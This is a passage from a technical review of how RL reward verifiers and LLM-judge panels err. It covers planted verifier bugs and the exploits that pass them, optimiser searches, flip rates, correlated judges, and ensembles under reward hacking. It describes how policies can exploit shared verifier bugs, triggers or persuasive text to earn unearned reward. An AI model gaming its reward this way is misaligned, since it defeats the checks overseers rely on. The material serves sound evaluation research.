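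In Knight's report, two faults very rarely caused failures on exactly the same inputs. More often, they caused failures together on some inputs and separately on others, so a comparison could still find them if the tests included inputs where only one program failed. Errors are harder to find by comparing verifiers, because two verifiers that are both wrong about a response always agree. Each of Knight's programs produced 241 bits of output, so two programs could both be wrong and still disagree.

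### Ray's planted bugs

Ray applied differential testing to verifiers with known bugs. For each of three kinds of task, Ray wrote a verifier with deliberate mistakes and a stricter version of it, then generated responses that would trigger the mistakes.

The maths tasks were simple arithmetic. The buggy verifier took the first number in the response as the answer, so a response that mentioned the right value and then ended with a different one could pass. The strict verifier required a marked final answer, rejected contradictory answers and allowed very little numeric error.

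The tool-call tasks required a request in JSON, a structured text format, to another program, such as one that sends an email. The buggy verifier checked only that the required fields were present, so a call to the wrong tool or with the wrong values could pass. In the code tasks, which included reversing a string and counting vowels, the buggy verifier ran only the visible tests and accepted programs that printed the expected text instead of returning it.

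The rule that generated each response also determined its correctness label, so Ray could calculate false-positive rates as well as compare verdicts. Ray ran the comparison with ten random seeds, each of which drew a subset of cases from one fixed pool.

| Task | Responses per seed | Incorrect | ρ+, buggy | ρ+, strict | Exploit-candidate rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 200 | 120 | 0.832 | 0 | 0.498 |
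| JSON tool calls | 500 | 500 | 0.869 | 0 | 0.869 |
| Code | 100 | 100 | 0.557 | 0 | 0.557 |

In the maths row, the buggy verifier accepted 0.832 × 120 ≈ 100 incorrect responses. The strict verifier rejected all of them, so they were all exploit candidates, making up about half of the 200 responses. (The calculated rate is 0.499. The published 0.498 suggests that the number of incorrect cases varied slightly between seeds.) The buggy maths and JSON verifiers were about equally bad at rejecting incorrect responses. Their exploit-candidate rates differ so much because 80 of the maths responses were correct and none of the JSON responses were.

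The lack of correct JSON and code responses also weakens the evidence for the strict verifiers, because a verifier that rejected everything would have had zero false positives on those cases too. Ray ran a smaller test with 20 programs modelled on the HumanEval benchmark, 4 correct and 16 incorrect. The buggy verifier accepted all 20, while the strict one accepted only the 4 correct ones. This is encouraging, but with only four correct programs, the 95% Wilson interval for the strict verifier's ρ− runs from 0% to 49%.

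Ray also added the strict checks one at a time and counted the wrong acceptances left after each.

| Task | Wrong acceptances as Ray added checks |
|---|---|
| Maths, of 120 | 100 → 28 (require a marked answer) → 28 (reject contradictions) → 0 (tighten the tolerance) |
| JSON, of 500 | 437 → 374 (check the tool) → 187 (check the values) → 124 (reject extra fields) → 62 (reject duplicate fields) → 0 (allow no surrounding text) |
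| Code, of 100 | 55 → 26 (require return values) → 0 (add hidden tests) → 0 (check the function name) → 0 (add a timeout) |

This is a useful way to decide which fix to make first, but the counts depend on the order of the checks. The contradiction check removed nothing, perhaps because the marker requirement had already removed the cases it would have caught. The last two code checks had nothing left to remove. A count of zero therefore doesn't show that a check is useless.

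The JSON counts are within one response of seven, six, three, two and one eighths of 500, and Ray lists eight kinds of JSON mutation. Each version of the verifier seems to have accepted certain kinds every time and rejected the others every time, with all eight about equally common. If so, the rate of 0.874 before any fixes mostly reflects that the verifier accepted seven of the eight kinds. Generating twice as many duplicate-field cases would change the rate without any change to the verifier.

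The confidence intervals don't cover this kind of uncertainty. For the maths ρ+, Ray's 95% interval runs from 0.824 to 0.841. Even 1,200 independent incorrect responses, the total across ten seeds, would give a wider Wilson interval, from about 0.810 to 0.852. Ray's interval is narrower because every seed drew from the same pool. It measures how much the rate varies between draws from that pool, but not how it would change for responses that a policy wrote.

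### Searching for exploits

Ray next asked whether feedback from a buggy verifier would lead a simple search to its bugs. In one test, a program rewrote the generated responses, kept those that were exploit candidates and modified them further. The exploit-candidate rates started at 0.513 for maths, 0.888 for JSON and 0.533 for code. After one round of selection, all three were 1.000. This shows that reworded responses can still trigger the bugs, which makes them much easier for a policy to find than bugs that only one exact string could trigger. The 1.000 isn't an estimate of how often exploit candidates occur, because the program kept only those.

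Two further tests used optimisers that chose among response templates. Template search keeps the templates that earn high rewards, mutates them and repeats. The other optimiser, a tabular policy gradient, gives each template a score that sets its probability of selection. In each round it samples a batch and uses the verifier's rewards to adjust the scores so that rewarded templates become more likely. The GRPO update works on the same principle, but adjusts a language model instead of a table of scores.

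Throughout, Ray recorded the verdicts the strict verifier would have given and measured the gap between the average reward and the average strict verdict. This gap equals the exploit-candidate rate minus the share of responses that only the strict verifier accepts. It can understate disagreement because disagreements in opposite directions cancel. Here none cancelled, so the gaps matched the exploit-candidate rates.

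| Optimiser and task | Reward from buggy verifier | Strict correctness, buggy reward | Strict correctness, strict reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template search, maths | 0.967 | 0.154 | 0.762 |
| Template search, JSON | 1.000 | 0.150 | 0.792 |
| Policy gradient, maths | 0.972 | 0.169 | 0.906 |
| Policy gradient, JSON | 1.000 | 0.178 | 0.916 |

The gap was between 0.80 and 0.85 with the buggy reward and necessarily zero with the strict reward, because the same verifier supplied both numbers. Comparing the last two columns is more informative, as it shows that the optimisers could reach mostly correct templates when the reward favoured them, but didn't when wrong templates earned the same reward.

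Ray concludes that optimisation amplifies verifier bugs. I expect this is true of many bugs, but these figures are weak evidence for it.

Over 100 trials per task, a search of the template pool found an exploit within two queries in 94 maths trials and 98 JSON trials, and within four queries in every trial. If the search drew templates at random, about 76% of maths draws and 86% of JSON draws must have been exploits, since 1 − 0.24² ≈ 0.94 and 1 − 0.14² ≈ 0.98. The optimisers ended with exploit rates of 80% to 81% on maths and 82% to 85% on JSON, so if the pools were similar, optimisation added little to random selection.

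The query counts therefore mainly reflect how densely Ray had filled the pool with exploits. If a real policy triggered a bug in one rollout out of 10,000, it would take about 28,000 rollouts to have a 94% chance of seeing it. Ray didn't train a language model, and acknowledges that these tests don't estimate exploit rates for one. The optimiser picks exploits from a list and never has to write them, so finding out whether a policy would write one requires real training runs.

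### Lower false positives from accepting less

A stricter verifier can have a lower ρ+ without being better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the invented batch from earlier, a verifier accepts 360 of 400 correct responses and 60 of 600 incorrect ones. If an added check rejects half of the accepted responses at random, the verifier accepts 180 correct responses and 30 incorrect ones on average. Its ρ+ falls from 10% to 5%, but ρ− rises from 10% to 55%, J drops from 0.8 to 0.4, and 14% of the rewards still go to incorrect responses. If this stricter verifier were the reference in a differential test of the original, the test would produce 210 exploit candidates, of which 180 would be correct responses.

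Ray replayed generated cases on open-source validators and found a similar trade-off, even though real checks aren't random. Coverage here means the share of responses that a validator could parse.

| Validator | Incorrect responses accepted | Correct responses rejected | All responses accepted | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 10 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 50 of 100 | 90% |
| Final-answer checker using SymPy, an algebra library | 0 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 40 of 100 | 76% |
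| jsonschema | 0 of 80 | none to test | 0 of 80 | 0% |

The ranking of the two checkers depends on how the designer labels ten debatable responses, which give the right value in prose but don't mark a final answer. If these count as incorrect, they are Math-Verify's only false positives, and the SymPy checker looks better. If they count as correct, there are 50 correct and 50 incorrect responses, Math-Verify makes no errors, and the SymPy checker rejects 10 of the 50 correct responses, for a ρ− of 20%. The verdicts and the 10% disagreement rate are the same in both cases.

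The jsonschema result is even less informative, because jsonschema accepted no incorrect responses only by failing to parse any of the 80 strings, much as crashes affected the results in Xin's audit. Ray therefore recommends reporting acceptance and coverage alongside ρ+.

Stricter tests can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of coding tasks in which a language model wrote new tests to repair weak test suites. The new tests were defective 61.9% of the time and rejected the reference solution.

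### Better references and real responses

Zhang checked how many exploit candidates were real errors when a language model wrote the responses. The tasks came from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each, and the reference was about 105 extra tests per exercise. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per exercise from a small model before training it. Of the solutions that passed the original tests, 15.3% failed the extra ones.

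The extra tests sometimes rejected correct code, so the 15.3% can't be treated as a false discovery rate. Zhang examined all 2,821 exploit candidates that had earned a reward during that model's training runs, using written rules that a person had approved, and confirmed only 47.57% as wrong (95% interval 36.4% to 60.5%, allowing for clustering by task). In many of the other cases the extra tests were at fault because they rejected correct code, used inputs that the exercise didn't allow or insisted on a convention that it never stated. Earlier versions of the rules had put the confirmed share at 68.84% and then 59.91%, so closer scrutiny attributed more of the disagreements to faults in the extra tests.

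On 313 of 378 exercises, the original and extra sets had no test in common, so a program could fail an original test and pass every extra one. The extra tests were therefore not simply a stricter version of the originals. Running both sets together would guarantee a stricter verifier, but it would keep the faulty tests.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of a faulty reference by choosing a domain small enough to compute every correct answer. Their tasks concern access rules that allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so a program can work out the right decision in each one and identify the features that determined it. The exact reward measures how accurately a model's explanation cites those features.

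Before training, the researchers compared several deliberately flawed verifiers with this exact reward. One used an outdated set of rules with one rule missing. Omitting the most important rule changed the decision in 10.11% of all situations. Differential testing against a second verifier with the same outdated rules would not detect these errors, because both verifiers would always make the same decision.

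They also measured selection error, which is how often a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. A verifier that checked only the decision had a selection error of 0.504, about chance, because good and bad explanations can accompany the same right decision. Another verifier, which rewarded explanations whose cited features were enough to determine the decision and ignored any irrelevant ones they added, had a selection error of 0.208. Selection error measures how well a verifier ranks explanations, which the average gap between its scores and the true scores can miss. If a verifier overrates every response by the same amount, the gap is large but the ranking is unchanged, and GRPO removes the shared excess when it subtracts the group's average.

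An exact reference also makes it possible to connect disagreement with training mathematically. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (2026) considers an idealised policy gradient and lets ε be the disagreement rate between a verifier and a perfect one, on responses sampled from the policy. If the gradient term ∇ log π for a single response never has a length greater than G, then:

‖gradient with the verifier − gradient with a perfect verifier‖ ≤ G · ε

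This is because each disagreement changes one reward by 1, which can shift that response's contribution by at most G. The difference approaches this limit when the errors all push the policy in the same direction, as systematic errors with a common trigger can. Errors that push in different directions partly cancel.

The bound requires both a perfect reference and responses from the current policy. Ray's rates meet neither condition. Zhang sampled from a real model but had an imperfect reference, while Arunkumar and colleagues had a perfect reference in their pre-training comparison but used constructed explanations.

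## Unstable verdicts and disagreement among judges

If a judge gives different verdicts on the same response, one of them is wrong. Detecting this requires no label or reference verifier, so repeating a call is one of the easiest checks to run. Polling several judges or measuring each one's confidence takes little more effort. However, all of these checks measure uncertainty, so they can miss verdicts that are confident but wrong.

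### Two kinds of flip rate

Suppose a judge evaluates one response 50 times, accepting it 43 times and rejecting it 7 times. Some researchers define the flip rate as the share of runs outside the majority, which is 7/50, or 14%. Others define it as the share of pairs of runs that give different verdicts. There are 43 × 7 = 301 such pairs out of 1,225, so the flip rate is 24.6%. If m is the probability of the less common verdict, the first definition gives m and the second gives 2m(1 − m). The second is nearly twice as large when flips are rare, and the two are equal when verdicts split evenly.

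Either way, the flip rate sets a minimum for the error rate. Only one verdict is correct, so the judge is wrong in at least a share m of its runs on that response. The flip rate sets no matching maximum, because the 43 acceptances could be the mistakes.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used the first definition. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared pairs of responses to 29 questions and either chose the better one or declared a tie. Each model judged each pair 50 times at temperature 1.0. (Temperature sets how random a model's choice of words is, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely word.) The mean flip rate was 13.6%, but the medians for the two judges were 4% and 6%, so a minority of questions produced most of the flips. One question reached 56%, which is possible only because the judges had three verdicts to choose from.

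*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) used the second definition and set the temperature to zero. In a pilot, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two weaker models' answers to each of 50 prompts ten times. The prompts came from Arena-Hard, a collection of difficult user requests. The flip rate was 6.4%. The verdict changed on only 10 prompts, and on those about a third of the pairs of verdicts differed. Ayyagari suspects that the remaining randomness comes from the servers, where rounding errors can depend on which other requests are running at the time, but didn't test this.

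| | Yagubyan | Ayyagari, pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Mean flip rate | 13.6% | 6.4% |
| Definition | runs outside the majority | pairs of runs that differ |
| Temperature | 1.0 | 0 |
| Runs per question | 50 | 10 |
| Order of the two responses | random in each run | fixed |
| Questions | 29, with closely matched responses | 50 from Arena-Hard |

The two figures define the flip rate differently, so they don't show that a temperature of zero halves it. On the first definition, the 6.4% would be between 3.6% and 4.8%, assuming that each unstable prompt split between two verdicts. The questions also differ. Yagubyan deliberately chose hard cases, pairs of nearly equal quality that the judges scored at about 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Shuffling the order also mixes position bias into the flip rate. If the counts follow each response rather than its position, a judge that always prefers whichever response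 comes first will seem to flip about half the time, even though its behaviour is completely predictable.

Yagubyan also tested the same two judges at temperature zero, where their flip rates fell from 13.3% to 2.8% and from 13.9% to 7.9%. This comparison is fairer but still imperfect, because the temperature-zero test used only ten runs. A judge that tossed a fair coin would average 44% of runs outside the majority over 50 runs but only 38% over ten, since small samples tend to be more lopsided. The pair-based definition avoids this problem because it averages 50% for a coin toss regardless of the number of runs.

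Ayyagari's full study covered four judges and ten candidate models. Flip rates ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on Arena-Hard to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AlpacaEval, another set of prompts. All judges ran at the same temperature and on the same cloud platform, so one judge's flip rate does not reliably predict another's. In both studies, judges chose the better of two responses, whereas a reward judge usually accepts or rejects a single response against a reference answer. Anyone training against a judge would need to measure that judge's flip rate on the training task.

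A common remedy is to run the judge several times and take the majority verdict. In Yagubyan's data, the majority verdict of 11 runs matched that of all 50 about 95% of the time, compared with 86.6% for a single run. Voting recovers the judge's usual verdict, which may not be the correct one. The judge in the earlier example accepts wrong answers 5% of the time in general but 60% of the time when they open with a confident phrase. A majority vote over 11 independent runs cuts the 5% to almost nothing and raises the 60% to 75%. The judge makes fewer mistakes overall, but the policy gains more from using the phrase than it did with a single run.

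### Votes, token probabilities and stated confidence

Vote entropy measures how evenly a panel of judges splits. If a share p of the judges accept a response, then:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A panel of five can produce only three values:

| Split | Calculation | Vote entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | no dissent | 0 |
| 4–1 | 0.8 × 0.322 + 0.2 × 2.322 | 0.722 |
| 3–2 | 0.6 × 0.737 + 0.4 × 1.322 | 0.971 |

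Vote entropy reaches its maximum of 1 when the panel splits evenly. On a small panel, a single dissenter brings it most of the way to that maximum. For a panel of fixed size, vote entropy ranks responses in the same order as a count of dissenters. It does not depend on which side won or whether the verdict is correct, so a unanimous panel scores 0 even if it accepts a wrong answer.

Token probabilities can separate some of these cases. When a language model reaches the point where it gives its verdict, it assigns a probability to every possible next word, including "correct" and "incorrect". If the log probabilities of those two words are −0.2 and −1.8, their probabilities are about 0.82 and 0.17, and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives 83% for "correct". A panel of five judges that all accept an answer at 99% has the same vote entropy as a panel of five that all accept it at 55%, but the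 second panel is much less certain.

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, describes two obstacles to measuring a judge's uncertainty from its token probabilities. Many companies no longer let users see these probabilities, and reasoning models deliberate before they answer. Once a judge has written an argument for accepting a response, the probability of "correct" may be close to 1 even if the case seemed doubtful at first. The remaining option is to ask the judge for its confidence as a percentage, but the study cites earlier work in which models' stated confidence was far too high.

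The Meta researchers tested how well three other signals that take little compute predict which verdicts change when someone pushes back, for example by claiming that three independent reviewers disagreed. They used nine models on 14 judging tasks, such as detecting toxic text. The best predictor was the size of the majority when all nine models judged the item without pressure. Its rank correlation with the rate of changed verdicts averaged 0.59 in magnitude, compared with 0.42 for consistency over repeated calls and 0.37 for stability when two opposing arguments swapped places.

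If only one signal can be used, polling different models seems better than calling one model repeatedly, at least for predicting which verdicts will change. But the researchers selected borderline items, and a changed verdict isn't the same as an error. A low flip rate also guarantees little. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most stable of the nine models under repetition and trivial changes to the prompt, with 2% of its verdicts changing, but 44% changed under sustained pushback. A reward judge doesn't normally face pushback, though a policy could learn to put persuasive text in its responses.

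### How many votes a panel is worth

Five judges that always make the same mistakes are worth no more than one. Effective sample size puts a number on this. If each of n judges has errors with variance σ², and every pair of judges has error correlation r, the average of their errors has variance σ²[1 + (n − 1)r]/n. The average of k independent errors has variance σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

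effective votes = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

This correction, applied here to judges, is the same one that reduced a group of eight rollouts to about 1.7 independent ones in Xin's study. The panel counts as n independent votes when r = 0 and as one vote when r = 1. As n grows, the effective number of votes approaches 1/r, so adding more judges of the same kind soon adds little.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine judge models from seven families. The judges labelled 1,000 items from each of three datasets, two of which ask whether one sentence follows from another. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct. A fourth test used 1,000 items from RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two responses.

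Nine judges whose votes have correlation r are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8r) independent votes. On RewardBench, Kohli measured r ≈ 0.44, which made the panel equivalent to 1.99 votes. On MNLI, the main dataset, r was 0.391 and the panel was equivalent to 2.18 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time on MNLI, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On the other three tests, the best judge beat the panel.

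Some of this correlation arises because people split on some items, and judges that side with the minority are all counted as wrong together. But on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature to 0.5 made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason before answering raised r to 0.456.

The evidence on whether to mix model families is less clear. In Kohli's panel, the correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families, but the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, was from different families, at 0.60. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shopping, found a larger gap, with 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Its 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 effective votes. Together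 they still beat every individual judge, which Kohli's panel did not, so a panel with few effective votes can still be useful.

Effective sample size is also a poor guide to how often all the judges are wrong at once, which is the case that matters most for exploitation. For example, nine judges that are each wrong 30% of the time, with r = 0.4, have an effective sample size of 2.1 votes. If they share a single verdict on 40% of items and err independently on the rest, all nine are wrong on 12% of items. If instead the items vary smoothly in difficulty (following a beta distribution with the same r), all nine are wrong on only about 4%. In Kohli's data, all the judges were wrong at once on 5.1% of items.

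### How well doubt finds errors

On ordinary data, disagreement does help to find mistakes. Kohli's judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and 29 of those verdicts (9.1%) were wrong. When at least one judge dissented, the majority was wrong 36.9% of the time. Reviewing every split vote would therefore have found about 251 of the panel's 280 errors, but it would have meant reviewing 681 items. The 9.1% error rate is still far too high to treat unanimity as proof. With independent judges of the same accuracy, it would have been about 0.02%.

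*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) compares several measures of doubt on five benchmarks by their AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong decision looks more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the table, "token doubt" is one minus the probability of each judge's preferred verdict, averaged over the panel, and "pooled entropy" is the entropy of the panel's average probability. SCUR, the paper's own method, fits a statistical model to the panel's token probabilities and, where the data allow, also tests whether verdicts stay the same when the order of the responses or the wording of the criteria changes.

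| Benchmark | Panel's error rate | Vote entropy | Token doubt | Pooled entropy | SCUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (human preferences) | 34.3% | 0.625 | 0.647 | 0.674 | 0.696 |
| HaluEval (made-up claims) | 19.4% | 0.667 | 0.718 | 0.728 | 0.732 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 23.0% | 0.744 | 0.693 | 0.787 | 0.794 |
| LLMBar (following instructions) | 37.1% | 0.585 | 0.498 | 0.623 | 0.654 |
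| LLMEval² (preferences) | 21.0% | 0.523 | 0.603 | 0.553 | 0.632 |

These scores are modest, with vote entropy averaging only 0.63. Vote entropy can take just a few values, so wrong and right decisions often tie, and it can't rank those. The measures work best on MMLU, which has an objective answer key. The half of MMLU decisions with the lowest pooled entropy had an error rate of 7.9%, about a third of the overall rate. On Chatbot Arena, the same selection lowered the rate only from 34.3% to 22.9%, perhaps because the "errors" there include differences of taste. The results for LLMEval² are very noisy because each test used only 40 items.

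Ba and colleagues also compared decisions in which the same judges had taken the same sides. Vote entropy can't distinguish between these decisions, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. Pooled entropy reached 0.61, token doubt 0.62 and SCUR 0.69. Changing the conditions seems to contribute a good deal to SCUR's lead. SCUR beat pooled entropy by less than 0.01 on HaluEval and MMLU, where the data included no changed conditions, and by 0.02 to 0.08 on the other three datasets. In one Chatbot Arena example, the panel was unanimous and wrong, and the only strong warning was that its token probabilities shifted unusually far under changed conditions.

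These benchmarks include no responses from models trained to satisfy the panel, and such training can make the panel's errors much more common.

### Reward-model ensembles

Researchers met this problem earlier in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a policy can raise its score by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. An obvious defence is to train an ensemble of reward models and combine their scores, in the hope that when one model overrates a response, the others won't.

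In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance of the models' scores. A larger reward model served as the ground truth and supplied the training preferences. In the more realistic version of the experiment, the researchers reversed a quarter of these preferences at random.

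The first test used the ensemble to choose the best of up to 12,500 sampled responses. With noisy labels, the true score eventually fell as the number of samples grew when the ensemble used the mean, but not when it used the minimum or the variance penalty. In reinforcement learning, those last two methods reduced this decline, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the original model prevented it. With a single reward model, that added penalty had to be 20 times as large, which lowered performance considerably.

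Disagreement worked well as a warning here, but the set-up favoured it. Random label noise does not consistently push reward models towards a particular kind of bad response, whereas human preferences can, for example if people tend to choose longer answers.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models for three tasks, two of them with human preference data. At each model size, they pretrained five copies of a language model with different seeds and turned each copy into five reward models per task, making 25 per task. The 25 were almost equally accurate on held-out data, but they often disagreed about the responses that optimisation favoured. When two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time on the summarisation and dialogue tasks. Reward models from the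 same pretraining run shared more of their errors, so ensembles that mixed pretraining runs worked better.

Even the mixed ensembles had shared weaknesses, which the policies exploited. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for quality, and the assistant overused formulaic answer formats. Every member of the ensemble gave these responses high scores. Changing the seed changes some of what a model learns from the data, but if length is associated with quality in the data, models trained with any seed are likely to learn that association.

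### Agreement after optimisation

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show mathematically why disagreement misses these errors. In a simple version of their model, judge j gives a response the score:

score_j = quality + c + u_j

Here c is an error that all the judges share on that response, and u_j is judge j's own error. If there are J judges and the errors are independent of one another, then:

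variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J

Disagreement here means the variance of the judges' scores around their average, which doesn't depend on c, the error all the judges share. Adding judges reduces the part of the error that shows up as disagreement, but not c. No statistic computed from the scores alone can recover c, because if every judge overrates a response by one point, the scores are the same as if the response were one point better. Telling these two cases apart requires outside evidence about quality or an added assumption.

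Search then makes the remaining error larger. Suppose a policy samples K responses and keeps the one with the highest average score across judges. If errors are normally distributed, and ignoring any fixed offset, the winner's score overstates its quality on average by at most √(2v ln K), where v is the variance of the average error. If each judge's error has variance 1, half of it shared across judges, then with K = 32 the limit is 2.63 for one judge, 2.08 for four and 1.86 for infinitely many. Four judges provide most of the possible reduction, but adding more cannot bring the limit to zero because averaging does not remove the shared error.

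Afrin and Shihab also tested real reward models on primary-school maths problems. A very small language model wrote 32 responses to each problem, and ensembles of up to five reward models were used to select one. On the 120 test problems, selecting by the average score of all five models gave a correct response 10.0% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the best single model. At least one correct response was available on 36.7% of the problems. Taking the minimum score or penalising disagreement gave 10.8%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the plain average. Ensembles reduced how much the scores overstated quality, but penalising disagreement added no detectable benefit. The test was severe, because the language model was right only about 3% of the time, and it involved selection among fixed samples with no training.

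Checking the panel against one stronger judge doesn't fully solve the problem of shared errors. Afrin and Shihab prove that random errors in the stronger judge can't be distinguished from errors the whole panel shares. When they tried two outside reward models as the standard of quality, the rank correlation between the two models was 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

In an invented example, five judges each accept a correct response 95% of the time and an ordinary wrong response 10% of the time, independently of one another. They also share a bug that makes them all accept any wrong response containing a certain trigger. Training then makes that trigger common.

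| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 50% | 40% |
| Wrong responses with the trigger | 2% | 40% |
| Other wrong responses | 48% | 20% |
| Responses with a split vote | 31% | 17% |
| Unanimous acceptances that are wrong | 5% | 56% |

The judges agreed more and more over the course of training, so their votes alone would not have revealed a problem. Before training, unanimous acceptance was good evidence that an answer was correct. Afterwards, fewer than half of the unanimously accepted answers were correct, even though the judges had not changed.

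Disagreement between reward models rose during training in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, where a single model supplied the reward and the policy learned to exploit errors that the others didn't all share. When the reward is the panel's combined score, those errors earn less reward, and a penalty for disagreement reduces it further. The errors that still earn a high reward are increasingly the ones the judges share. A rise in disagreement is therefore still a good reason to inspect responses, and it is more likely to appear if some judges are left out of the reward. A fall is much harder to interpret, since it can mean either that the policy has improved or that it has found a shared bug. None of these studies labeled a sample of unanimously accepted responses before and after training against a panel, which would be the direct test.

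## Estimating error rates with few or no trusted labels

Verifier verdicts are much easier to collect than trusted labels, so several methods use many verdicts to reduce the number of labels an auditor needs, and a few use no labels at all. Each method replaces the missing labels with an assumption about how the verifier errs, and training can make many of these assumptions false.

### Correcting an acceptance rate

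Suppose an auditor already knows ρ+ and ρ− and wants to know how often the policy is right. The share of responses that the verifier accepts is p = ρ+ + J·a, where a is the policy's accuracy. Solving for a gives:

a = (p − ρ+) / J

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. If a verifier accepts 60% of responses, with ρ+ = 0.10 and ρ− = 0.05, then J = 0.85 and the policy's accuracy is (0.60 − 0.10) / 0.85, or about 59%.

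The correction is small here because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. The verifier wrongly accepts about 4% of all responses and wrongly rejects about 3%. If the same verifier judged a policy that was right only 5% of the time, it would accept 14% of responses, almost three times the true accuracy.

In practice the error rates are estimates too. Suppose they come from m₀ incorrect and m₁ correct labelled responses, and that the acceptance rate comes from n other responses. The variance of the corrected accuracy is then approximately:

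[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − a)²·ρ+(1 − ρ+)/m₀ + a²·ρ−(1 − ρ−)/m₁] / J²

Dividing by J² greatly increases the variance when the verifier is weak. The table compares two verifiers that both accept 60% of a very large batch, with error rates estimated from 100 correct and 100 incorrect responses.

| | Good verifier | Poor verifier |
|---|---|---|
| ρ+ | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| ρ− | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| J | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Corrected accuracy | 59% | 50% |
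| 95% interval | 55% to 63% | 17% to 83% |

Labelling 200 random responses and ignoring the verifier would give an interval of about ±7 percentage points. The good verifier improves on that, while the poor one makes the estimate far worse. Lee and colleagues show that, if the two error rates are equal, the correction beats labels alone only if J is at least 0.71, even in the most favourable case, where the policy is right half the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met this condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on the easier AlpacaEval.

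An auditor can include all of this uncertainty by resampling. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether comments by different peer reviewers were similar, and estimated its error rates from 164 labelled pairs. The researchers redrew the reviewed papers and both error rates 10,000 times and applied the correction each time.

The formula can also give impossible answers. If the good verifier accepted only 8% of responses, the corrected accuracy would be −2.4%. Either the acceptance rate is low by chance or ρ+ is no longer 0.10. Rounding the answer up to zero would hide this warning. *Catching One in Five* (2026) discusses a batch of an AI agent's conversations in which a judge reported no failures. Without human labels, that result puts no upper limit on the true failure rate, because a judge that can't detect failures would also report zero.

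### Reusing error rates on another policy

Lee and colleagues show that ρ+ and ρ− can be measured once and the correction applied throughout training, as long as the policy's accuracy is the only thing that changes. Some other corrections fail even then. One of them fails because it reuses an earlier estimate of the share of accepted responses that are correct, and that share depends on the policy's accuracy.

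However, the error rates may differ between models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges mark two models' answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The correction magnified the mistake because it also divides any mismatch in the error rates by J.

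Training also turns a policy into a different model. Suppose the good verifier's ρ+ rises from 0.10 to 0.50 because the policy has learned a trigger, while the policy's accuracy stays at 59%. The verifier now accepts 76% of responses. Correcting with the error rates from before training gives an accuracy of 78%, a false improvement of 19 points. The correction therefore still works when accuracy changes if the verifier's errors are random, but it can't be trusted if they are systematic.

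### Combining a few labels with many verdicts

If the labelled responses are a random sample from the current policy, the auditor doesn't have to assume that old error rates still hold. Suppose the auditor labels 100 of the policy's responses and finds 55 correct. The verifier accepted 57 of those 100 but accepts 60% of the policy's responses overall. The sample therefore seems to contain slightly too few good responses, and adding the three-point difference to the labelled accuracy gives an estimated accuracy of 58%.

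This method is called prediction-powered inference. A refinement, PPI++, multiplies the adjustment by a weight chosen to minimise the variance. As J approaches zero, so does the weight, so with a useless verifier the estimate relies on the labels alone. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly found that Gemma was ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7 that excluded the true lead of 4.8.

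Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, instead estimate the accuracy and both error rates together. Their method, constrained maximum likelihood, takes a small set of responses with both human labels and verdicts, and a much larger set with verdicts only. All the responses must come independently from the same model. Each labelled response falls into one of four groups, with these probabilities:

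| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | a(1 − ρ−) | (1 − a)ρ+ |
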